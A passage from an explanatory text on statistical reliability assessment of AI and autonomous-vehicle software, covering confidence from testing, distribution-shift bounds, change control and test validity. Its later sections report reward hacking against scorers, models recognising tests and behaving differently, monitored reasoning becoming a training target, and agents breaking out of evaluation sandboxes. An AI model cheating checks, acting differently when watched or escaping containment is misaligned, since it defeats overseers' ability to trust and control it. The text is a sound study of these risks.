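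An assessor seldom knows λ but can say how much they doubt that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought there was a 5 percent chance that the tests were positively correlated and a 5 percent chance that they were negatively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the lowest confidence these assessors could justify rose at first, almost as fast as under independence, but then levelled off and fell towards zero.

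A long run of tests without a failure can be a reason to lose confidence. If a good system still has some small failure rate, independent tests should eventually produce a failure. After enough successes, the better explanation may be that the tests are all easy, or that the oracle misses failures. The falling curve is a worst case over all the priors that the assessors' statements allow, not a description of what a typical assessor should believe. It still suggests that after a very long run without failures, engineers would learn more from checking their tests than from extending the run.

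In their paper on possibly correlated tests, Salako and Zhao found two situations in which confidence does not collapse. One is a system simple enough that it might have no faults. With 70 percent prior confidence that the system is fault-free and 5 percent that its test results are positively correlated, their formula gives a worst-case confidence that levels off at about 93 percent. They see this as plausible for a nuclear protection system but not for the learned software in a vehicle.

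When some failures occur during the test, a success after a failure shows that one failure does not always lead to another. A long record with a few isolated failures can therefore eventually support more confidence than a perfect record of the same length. Each extra failure still greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones.

### What the failure log leaves out

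Suppose a monitor in an automated vehicle either allows each planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false alarm) or by missing a hazard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when the log records a failure but not its type.

Whether an assessor distinguishes between kinds of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can then greatly change how much testing is needed. In one example, the assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that a monitor fails on no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, and assumes that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, which raises the confidence to 95 percent for a slightly higher limit, and then fails once. If the assessor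 ignores the kind of failure, about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions restore 95 percent confidence. If the assessor takes the kind into account, the worst case requires about 10¹³.

To see why, suppose the failure was a false alarm. One monitor that meets the target could fail almost entirely by missing hazards. A false alarm from that monitor would be very unlikely, so the failure is strong evidence that the monitor under test is not that one. An assessor who looks only at total failure rates compares a monitor at the target with one slightly worse. Both would fail about equally often, so the failure is only weak evidence that the monitor under test misses the target.

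If the assessor can set a minimum only for the total failure rate, and not for each kind of failure, the worst case is even harsher. A good monitor might then be incapable of raising false alarms, so after a single false alarm, no amount of further success restores any confidence in the monitor.

Using incomplete data "conservatively" can therefore give an optimistic answer, because the method's guarantee covers only the evidence and model the assessor supplies. When the kinds of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures and taking the lowest. Their figures are illustrative and don't come from a real vehicle's log. At ten decisions a second, one vehicle would need about 2,850 years to make 9 × 10¹¹ decisions.

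Recording the kind of failure can also be difficult. When the monitor allows a manoeuvre, the outcome shows whether that was right, but when it brakes, a safe arrival doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulator, so the label is only as accurate as the simulation.

### 479 disengagements

California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, in which a vehicle leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues re-analysed 479 of them, reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled the count for each company in month t as a Poisson variable with mean

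exp(α + βt) × miles driven that month,

so that β measures the monthly change in disengagements per mile. The table shows their results, with β converted to a percentage.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month (%) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0 | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6 | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8 | 1.12 |

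Waymo had the lowest rate of disengagements per mile, and Zoox's rate was seven times as high. Waymo had the most disengagements, almost four times as many as Zoox, but it drove about 2.7 million miles, while Zoox drove about 98,000. Calculating a rate requires both the number of disengagements and the miles driven, which statisticians call the exposure.

The last column shows overdispersion, or how much more the monthly counts vary than counts of independent events would. A Poisson model predicts a dispersion of 1. Waymo's value of 2.03 means that the squared deviations were about twice as large as expected, perhaps because difficult routes or bad weather caused clusters of disengagements. To allow for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard errors by the square root of the dispersion. This raised the standard error of Waymo's slope of −0.021 from 0.011 to 0.016, so its apparent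 weak improvement was no longer distinguishable from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the same correction. Zoox's flat trend is weak evidence because the company drove too few miles.

The correction widens the error bars but doesn't explain the clusters. The analysis also combines all of a company's vehicles, which may have differed, and the companies could change routes and software during the two years.

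A falling disengagement rate doesn't prove greater safety either. A vehicle can behave dangerously without anyone taking over, and Zhao and colleagues point out that as the software improves, human supervisors may trust it more and become slower to intervene when they should. The rate could then fall partly because supervision had become worse. They also warn that treating the rate as a measure of safety encourages companies to improve it.

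Developers of AI agents could run the same analysis with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles, but Pan and colleagues found no public collection of field data that would allow it. Existing registries describe individual incidents but don't record how much the agents were used, so readers can't tell whether ten reported cases of an agent deleting a customer's files came from ten thousand tool calls or ten billion.

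## What can be guaranteed when the input distribution changes?

A measured failure rate applies only to the operational profile in which it was measured. When the profile changes, an engineer usually has labelled data from the old conditions but only unlabelled inputs from the new ones. In the streaming example, such data were consistent with either a rise or a fall in the model's score. Every published guarantee therefore adds an assumption, and an engineer has to ask whether that assumption can be checked and how much error the bound still allows.

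### The same inputs with different answers

Suppose a vehicle's sign classifier uses two features, colour and shape. In its home country, every stop sign is a red octagon and every other sign is a blue circle. The vehicle then moves to a country where one sign in ten combines the features differently.

| Sign | Share at home (%) | Share abroad (%) | Answer if colour decides | Answer if shape decides |
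|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | 50 | 45 | Stop | Stop |
| Blue circle | 50 | 45 | Other | Other |
| Red circle | 0 | 5 | Stop | Other |
| Blue octagon | 0 | 5 | Other | Stop |

A classifier that uses colour makes no mistakes abroad if colour determines the correct label, but mislabels 10 percent of the pictures if shape does. The labelled data from home and the unlabelled pictures from abroad are the same in both cases, so any estimate of its error must be wrong by at least five percentage points in one of them. Any label for a red circle or a blue octagon is wrong in exactly one of the two cases, so no classifier trained only on the data from home can be guaranteed to have an error below 5 percent in both.

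Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a new distribution can't be determined unless some assumption fixes P(Y | X), the relation between input and answer, on the new inputs. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old distribution and the new inputs. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

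Narrowing the possibilities to two ordinary kinds of shift is not enough. Suppose a clinic's classifier labels patients as infected if they have a fever. In the old data, half the patients are infected. Fever occurs in 90 percent of infected patients and 30 percent of the others, so the classifier is wrong for 20 percent of patients. Later, the share of patients with fever falls from 60 to 36 percent.

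- Under covariate shift, the chance of infection stays at 75 percent with a fever and 12.5 percent without one. The error is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 17 percent.
- Under label shift, infection has become rarer, and only 10 percent of patients now have it. The error is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 28 percent.

The error has fallen in one case and risen in the other, and the temperature records can't show which has happened.

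### Total variation distance

The simplest guarantee assumes a limit on how far the whole distribution of inputs and answers has moved. The total variation distance between an old distribution P and a new one Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

A classifier error is one such event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance. A classifier with a 2 percent error rate therefore has at most a 7 percent error rate on any distribution within a distance of 0.05. Nobody can lower this limit without further information, because the shift might replace 5 percent of the demands, all classified correctly, with demands that the classifier gets wrong.

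The distance is hard to estimate for several reasons. It covers the answers as well as the inputs, and the new answers are missing. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound that separates the two parts:

new error ≤ old error + average change in the correct answers + TV(old inputs, new inputs).

Unlabelled data provides information only about the last term, and even that is hard to measure for photographs. Two batches of 1,000 pictures from the same street will have no picture in common, so comparing their raw frequencies would give a distance of 1 when the true distance is 0. Without assumptions about the distributions, no finite sample is enough to estimate the distance accurately.

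Total variation also counts differences that don't affect the classifier. If a camera pixel gets stuck at full brightness and was never that bright in earlier pictures, the distance reaches its maximum of 1. The bound then allows an error rate of 100 percent, even if the classifier doesn't use the pixel.

### The domain-adaptation bound

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that counts only differences that matter to the kind of classifier in use. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce. For any classifier h in H,

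new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + D + λ.

D is half the HΔH-divergence. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves this lowest sum.

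1. On new inputs, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. They disagree on new inputs at most D more often than on old inputs.
3. On old inputs, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as the sum of their old errors.

Adding these up gives the old error of h, D, and both errors of h*, which together make λ.

In the road-sign example, suppose H contains only the colour rule and the shape rule. They always agree at home but disagree on 10 percent of signs abroad, so D is 10 percent. One of the rules is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The colour rule's error abroad is therefore at most 10 percent, and it equals 10 percent if the shape rule is the correct one.

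D can be estimated from unlabelled samples if H is simple enough. But a large neural network can represent so many rules that, for almost any set of new pictures, some pair of rules will agree on the old pictures and disagree on the new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that if a classifier can easily tell old inputs from new ones, the divergence is large and the bound is loose. Foggy pictures are easy to tell from clear ones, so the bound would probably permit almost any error for a network that classifies road signs.

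The remaining term, λ, can't be checked without new labels. Suppose a government swaps the meanings of two equally common signs. The pictures don't change, so D is 0, but a classifier that was always right is now always wrong, and λ is 100 percent. Methods based on the bound usually assume λ is small. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), a paper on finding what an opinion in a text refers to, treats λ as a constant that training can't affect and works on the other two terms.

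Developers often train a network to represent old and new inputs similarly, which lowers the divergence D. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that this may not help if no single classifier does well on both kinds of data. The classifier may also need the features that distinguish old inputs from new ones.

More recent work extends this approach but keeps the unknown term. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies models that predict human-readable concepts and then use them to predict the answer. Its bound has the same three parts, plus a fourth for errors in the predicted concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner receives unlabelled new data and must either return a predictor with low error or reject the data. Rejecting unfamiliar data is sensible for a safety-critical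 system, but the learner cannot detect from unlabelled pictures that a government has swapped the meanings of two signs. This guarantee therefore also needs an assumption that connects the new answers to the old ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a road sign, and engineers compute the size of its error on each of 99 held-out pictures with measured distances. If the 90th smallest error is 4 metres, they report every new estimate as a range of plus or minus 4 metres.

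The range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90 percent if the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will have wide ranges.

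The probability is an average over all conditions. Suppose 20 percent of the old pictures show fog, and the range contains the true distance 97.5 percent of the time in clear weather but only 60 percent of the time in fog. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 90 percent. If fog later appears in half the pictures, coverage falls to about 79 percent. A guarantee for every individual input would avoid this, but *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier results showing that if such a guarantee has to hold for every distribution, it generally requires ranges of infinite average length.

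Tibshirani and colleagues restore the average coverage by weighting each held-out error, and the new case, by the density ratio used in importance weighting. In the example, foggy pictures get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and clear ones get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The engineers then widen the range until it covers errors with 90 percent of the total weight. The guarantee is exact if the weights are right and P(Y | X) hasn't changed.

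Unlabelled pictures can help estimate the weights, but they can't confirm that P(Y | X) has stayed the same. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the weights are much easier to estimate if the whole shift comes from one simple variable, such as the weather here, because then only that variable's frequencies matter.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each held-out case. For 80 clear and 20 foggy pictures with the weights above, this gives 100² / 156.25 = 64, so the 100 weighted pictures provide about as much information as 64 unweighted ones.

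Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input features each. They aimed for 90 percent coverage and created a covariate shift by resampling the test data. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2 percent of cases without the shift and 82.2 percent with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with weights estimated from unlabelled data. The method is far easier to apply to five features than to the thousands of pixels in a photograph.

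### When exchangeability fails

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss of coverage for any kind of shift. Their method uses weights that the engineer fixes in advance, usually larger for more recent cases. If the cases are independent,

coverage ≥ target − 2 Σ uᵢ TV(case i, new case),

where uᵢ is the weight of case i divided by the total weight, including a weight of 1 for the new case. If the cases turn out to be exchangeable, the weights cost none of the guaranteed coverage.

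In the fog example, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.3. A slightly sharper form of the bound replaces 2 × 0.3 with 2 × 0.3 − 0.3² = 0.51. This form guarantees only 39 percent coverage, while true coverage is 79 percent. Because all the old cases come from a single distribution, the simple total variation argument gives a better guarantee of 60 percent.

The bound is more useful for gradual drift. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each new case. With 1,000 equally weighted old cases, the average distance to the new case is about 0.05, so coverage could fall by as much as 10 percentage points. If each old case instead gets 99 percent of the weight of the case after it, the loss is at most 2 × 0.0001 / (1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points.

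The same weights provide no guarantee immediately after a sudden change. Once k labelled cases have arrived from the new conditions, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, so it could still be about 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300.

Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger form of the bound that compares only the distributions of the model's errors, not of the full inputs, so a stuck pixel that the model ignores does not weaken the guarantee. Engineers do not know the distribution of new errors until labels arrive, so they have to judge in advance whether the drift is likely to be slow. Barber and colleagues say that determining from the data whether coverage will hold remains an important open question.

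A test of the method used two and a half years of Australian electricity records to predict the power transferred between two states. The ranges from ordinary conformal prediction contained the true value in 85.2 percent of cases, against a target of 90 percent. Weighting recent cases more heavily raised this coverage to 89.0 percent. Using such weights to fit the model as well gave 89.3 percent and narrower ranges. Shuffling the records, which makes them exchangeable, brought the ordinary method's coverage to 89.9 percent.

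A larger shift reduced coverage more. One experiment used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote in 1,957 other counties in the 2020 American presidential election. Ordinary conformal prediction with a linear model covered only 74.3 percent of those other counties.

### Certificates for a whole neighbourhood of distributions

Certificates against adversarial perturbations usually protect one input at a time. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, instead bound the average error on every distribution within a stated distance. They use the Hellinger distance H, defined by

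H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z) Q(z)),

where the sum runs over all combinations z of input and answer. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the old error is ε and the distance is at most ρ, then

new error ≤ ε + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²) ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),

provided that ρ² is no more than 1 − √ε. For an old error of 2 percent, this gives 7.8 percent at a distance of 0.1, 17 percent at 0.2 and 58 percent at 0.5. An increase in fog from 20 to 32 percent of pictures, with nothing else changed, is a distance of 0.1.

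The table shows what can be guaranteed under different assumptions for a sign classifier with a 2 percent error rate when the share of foggy pictures rises from 20 to 50 percent.

| What the engineer knows | Highest possible new error (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of weather has changed | 5 |
| The Hellinger distance is at most 0.23 | 20 |
| The total variation distance is at most 0.3 | 32 |

The error reaches the first figure if all the old mistakes were in fog, where the classifier would then be wrong 10 percent of the time. The other two figures are higher because they also cover every other shift of the same size, including ones chosen to give more weight to inputs the classifier gets wrong. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for a set of images and a set of reviews. The true errors always lay within the certified limits, but there was a clear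 gap between them. The researchers attribute this partly to the limits covering every shift of the same size.

The certificate can also be tight, matching the actual error rate. In another experiment, similar to the road-sign example, handwritten digits from 0 to 4 were coloured green and those from 5 to 9 red, then the colours were reversed in some of the test data. If a classifier relies entirely on colour and makes no mistakes on the original data, reversing the colours of 10 percent of the digits gives it a 10 percent error rate. The Hellinger distance is again about 0.23, and with unlimited data the formula gives exactly 10 percent.

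Weber and colleagues knew the distance in that experiment because they had created the shift. They describe estimating it from real data as largely an open problem. An engineer can therefore calculate how much error a given distance would allow but usually can't show that next month's data will stay within that distance.

The method needs only the average and variance of a bounded score, so it works on large models without access to their internals. Weber and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier and to two language models, BERT on reviews and DeBERTa on sentence pairs. In principle it would also apply to a much larger chat model, given a grader that scores each answer between 0 and 1. It would be difficult, though, to bound the Hellinger distance between the test prompts and the prompts users will write. If every new prompt mentions a product that didn't exist during testing, that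 distance is 1, even if the model answers the new prompts just as well.

### Measuring how far the inputs move

Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring how far inputs have moved, not whether they overlap. It is the average distance between partners when optimal transport pairs old cases with new ones. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, combine it with randomized smoothing, but use a single noisy copy of each input instead of a vote over many. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the average movement is at most d, accuracy falls by at most

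2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The proof assumes that the correct answers don't change as the inputs move.

The distance can also be measured in units other than pixels. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues measure how much the red, green and blue channels are multiplied, on a logarithmic scale where 1 stands for a doubling. With σ = 1, an average shift of 0.25, such as making red 19 percent stronger, lowers accuracy by at most 10 points. A shift that doubles red and halves green has a length of 1.41, for which the bound allows a loss of up to 52 points.

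Another way to smooth small CIFAR-10 images is to choose one colour channel at random and rescale it so that its brightest value is 1. The rescaling cancels any factor by which the colour shift multiplied that channel, so the certified accuracy was the same, 87.1 percent, for colour shifts of any size.

That result depends on a formula that describes the shift exactly. Nobody has such a formula for real fog, and Kumar and colleagues list weather among the harder cases for future work. Measuring fog by pixel differences doesn't help much. The brightening fog that far exceeded a single picture's certified radius is a pixel change of length 10. For a change that large, with σ = 0.5, the bound allows accuracy to fall to zero.

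### Are weak assumptions and monitoring enough?

Engineers may reply that these bounds guard against shifts that seldom occur, and that a reasonable assumption about the likely shift, combined with monitoring, is enough in practice. The electricity experiment supports this view, since a rough guess that recent data is more relevant restored almost all the lost coverage.

Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's error on new data from its confidence, using a method called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 8 percent of labelled old pictures wrong. The tester finds the confidence level that 8 percent of those pictures fall below. If 15 percent of the new pictures fall below the same level, the estimated new error is 15 percent. The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across artificial corruptions, repeated collections of the same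 kind of data and shifts from practical uses.

But the method can fail without warning. A sign classifier that relies on colour may be just as confident about a red circle as about a red octagon. The estimated error would then be zero, whether colour or shape determines the correct label. Garg and colleagues say that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts. Such failures don't require a contrived example. In churn experiments by Leest and colleagues, importance weighting after a failed join was less accurate than assuming that nothing had changed.

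Monitoring helps much more when it includes new labels. Suppose a person checks 20 randomly chosen pictures a day, and the engineers investigate whenever three or more are wrong. If the classifier's error rate jumps from 2 to 20 percent, they have a 79 percent chance of noticing on the first full day. At the old error rate, a false alarm would occur about once in 140 days. If they then label 300 pictures from the new conditions and find 21 mistakes, they can estimate the error rate at roughly 4 to 10 percent without any assumption about how the distribution changed. This estimate is much more precise than any of the certificates for photographs.

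The reply is therefore good when labels arrive quickly, a day of extra mistakes is tolerable, and failures are common enough to show up in small samples. It is much weaker for a system with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. If the failure rate rose tenfold to one in 1,000, a person checking 20 demands a day would see a failure about once every 50 days.

Bounds that add a fixed amount to the error rate also don't help when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, a total variation distance of 0.001 between the original and shifted input distributions allows the rate to rise to 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times as high. Barber and colleagues make the same point about conformal prediction with very small error targets.

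A limit on ratios is more useful for rare failures. If no combination of input and answer becomes more than k times as common, the failure rate can rise at most k-fold. Fog that goes from 20 to 50 percent of pictures becomes 2.5 times as common, so if only the weather mix changes, a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ rises to at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. Weather records can support the ratio of 2.5, but they can't confirm that the new fog is like the old. For a kind of input that never occurred before, such as the first red circle, the ratio is infinite, so it puts no limit on the failure rate.

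## When does test evidence stop applying to the deployed system?

Bounds on distribution shift assume that the inputs may change but the tested system does not. In practice, developers replace models, rewrite prompts and add tools, sometimes within days of a test. They also use test results to improve the system, which makes the same tests less informative. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use.

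### Changes to the system

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. When engineers change the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow, they should document the change and retest the parts it affects. For the airline agent that rebooks passengers, the configuration includes the model version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and their permissions, the documents the agent can search, and the software that serves the model.

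Change control is the routine for managing such changes. An engineer proposes a change, lists the test results that depend on the changed part and repeats those tests. The new version then goes to a few users first, with the old one ready to restore. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety argument templates for Britain's defence science laboratory, including one for later changes. It covers whether the agreed changes and the infrastructure for making them are adequate, and whether engineers implement and deploy the changes correctly. Deployment matters because a change to the serving software can degrade answers even when the trained weights stay the same, as Anthropic found in 2025.

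For the airline agent, the retest triggers might look like this.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All tests of the agent's behaviour | Tests of code that doesn't depend on the model, such as a permission check on refunds |
| Reworded system prompt | All tests of behaviour, starting with the tasks the new wording concerns | Tests of code that doesn't depend on the model |
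| New reply format for one tool | Tasks that use the tool, with and without injected faults | Tasks that never call it |
| Updated documents | Questions for which the search now returns different passages | Questions for which it returns the same passages |
| New chips or number format | A comparison of outputs on a fixed set of tasks | Tests of behaviour, if the outputs match |

Engineers need to justify each entry in the last column. In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change in one module can't affect another. But a language model processes its instructions, tool descriptions and conversation as one text, so the description of a new baggage tool could change how the agent handles a refund. Engineers can check for this by rerunning a sample of the tasks they believe are unaffected.

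A sound argument that a change affects only a few demands saves a lot of testing. Suppose the old version handled 30,000 demands without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴ per demand with 95 percent confidence, and the change affects only 2 percent of demands. If the new version then handles 600 of the affected demands without a failure, it fails on at most 0.5 percent of them, with 95 percent confidence. The affected demands add at most 0.02 × 0.005 = 10⁻⁴ to the failure rate, so the overall rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ with at least 90 percent confidence. Supporting the same claim from scratch would take about 11,500 failure-free demands. But if the change actually affects 10 percent of demands, the new version hasn't been tested on most of the affected ones, and the claim has no basis.

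Regression testing means rerunning old tests on a new version to check that what used to work still does. Engineers usually add a test for every failure they fix. An agent's results vary from run to run, so one new failure doesn't show that a change broke something. Suppose a task succeeded in all ten runs before a change and in seven of ten afterwards. If the change made no difference, all three failures would still fall in the second group about one time in ten, so it is worth running the task again before blaming the change.

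Some changes come without notice, such as when a supplier updates a model. Pan and colleagues suggest watching for errors on sentinel cases, a fixed set of inputs that engineers run repeatedly. Because the inputs stay the same, worse results probably mean that something in the system has changed.

Reviews can also follow a calendar. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months under this framework. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk. Six months is a long time for a product that changes weekly, so the requirement to revise reports after these changes probably matters more.

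Systems that modify themselves would need retesting most often. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every self-update the system keeps as a repair, with its own version number, independent tests, and a comparison of failures before and after the update. They also want a person to confirm consequential changes.

### Tests that become training targets

A test set also loses value when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of an agent, all with a true success rate of 80 percent, and tests each on 1,000 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will average about 82.4 percent. The team would then report an improvement of more than two points that would disappear on a fresh set of tasks.

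Test results are weaker evidence about the deployed system when developers have trained it on the tests. If an injector always produces the same timeout message, developers can train an agent to retry whenever it sees those words. The agent will then score well on that fault but may still fail when another tool words its error differently. Similarly, an image classifier trained on pictures that resemble the test corruptions will score well on those corruptions but may still fail on others.

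Holding back some kinds of fault, as Mintun and colleagues recommend for corruptions, gives some protection, but only until the team changes the system in response to a held-back test. That test is then part of development, so a team that retests often needs a supply of new faults.

Using known failures in development can still make a system safer. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from the observed failures. The company says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. Although this is OpenAI's own account, it is a good reason to keep repairing known failures. But the improved score can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail in ways nobody has seen.

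A monitor can become a training target too. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If the grader also penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines therefore recommend hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

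### Exploiting the scorer

An agent can also get a good score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers or altering the program that checks its work. This is called reward hacking when it happens in training. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

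The top of that range is about 24 times the bottom. Testing more tasks wouldn't close the gap, because it comes from the definition of success and not from chance. The estimate is higher if cheating runs count as successes. For a reliability claim, the argument for counting them as failures is stronger, because a customer who asks for working software and gets a program that merely passes the checks has not received correct service. This choice may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly.

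### Recognising a test

Even perfectly scored tests can't show how a model will behave in deployment if it behaves well only when it believes it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness (reasoning in which the model refers to being tested) rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The researchers also reported evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to act covertly.

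Reliability statistics treat tests as a sample of use. To see what recognition does to that assumption, let q be the share of demands on which the model believes it is in a test. Then

failure rate = q × (failure rate when it believes so) + (1 − q) × (failure rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model never misbehaves on demands it classifies as tests, and misbehaves on 1 percent of all others. If it correctly classifies 90 percent of tests, the measured failure rate is 0.1 percent. If it also misclassifies 5 percent of real demands as tests, the failure rate in use is 0.95 percent, more than nine times as high. If it correctly classifies every test, 30,000 tests will produce no failures and seem to support an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate, but the rate in use will still be 95 times that limit.

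If a model detects that it is being tested in every test case, the test set has no examples of how it behaves otherwise. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because it can only reweight examples that are in the test set. Running more of these tests only adds to false confidence, because they leave out the same behavior.

At a rate of 20.6 percent, testers could discard the affected runs and still keep almost four fifths of the total. This works only if the model writes down what it recognises and the remaining tasks still represent actual use, and neither is assured. The tests that a model recognises most easily may be those with an obvious temptation to misbehave, which testers need most.

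Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using tasks like those in real deployment. OpenAI says an evaluation is most useful when it reflects the mix of real tasks and how long they run. Its September 2026 guidelines also call for tracking whether models recognise tests, and for thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold helps only if the measurement detects recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

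Evidence that doesn't come from tests is therefore valuable. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong evaluations do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Only the second claim depends mainly on tests. The claim about internal use avoids much of the problem, although it covers only what the monitors could detect.

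However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

### Containing the test

Testers often reduce a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do, and in 2026 this led to real attacks. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's August report found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Pan and colleagues also cite incident reports on tests from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. They count these incidents as reliability failures because the test itself went outside its stated envelope.

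They recommend isolated sandboxes, networks that block every connection not explicitly allowed, lists of permitted targets, and kill switches. A monitor should compare each action's target and purpose with those authorised for the test, since an attack on a practice server and one on a real company can use the same commands.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work that could run code or reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The extra monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

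These measures did not prevent another escape. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

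In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is fault injection applied to the test equipment, and its results stop applying just as other test results do, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor.

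Containment also makes tests less realistic. An agent that can't reach the live internet may find it easier to tell that its customers and websites are fake. Testers can make the sandbox more realistic by copying real services into it, but they can't copy all of the internet.

### How evidence enters a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The table sketches one for the sign classifier, using invented figures.

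| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 misses a stop sign on at most one approach in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence |
| Envelope | Listed city routes in daylight, one type of camera, fog up to a stated density |
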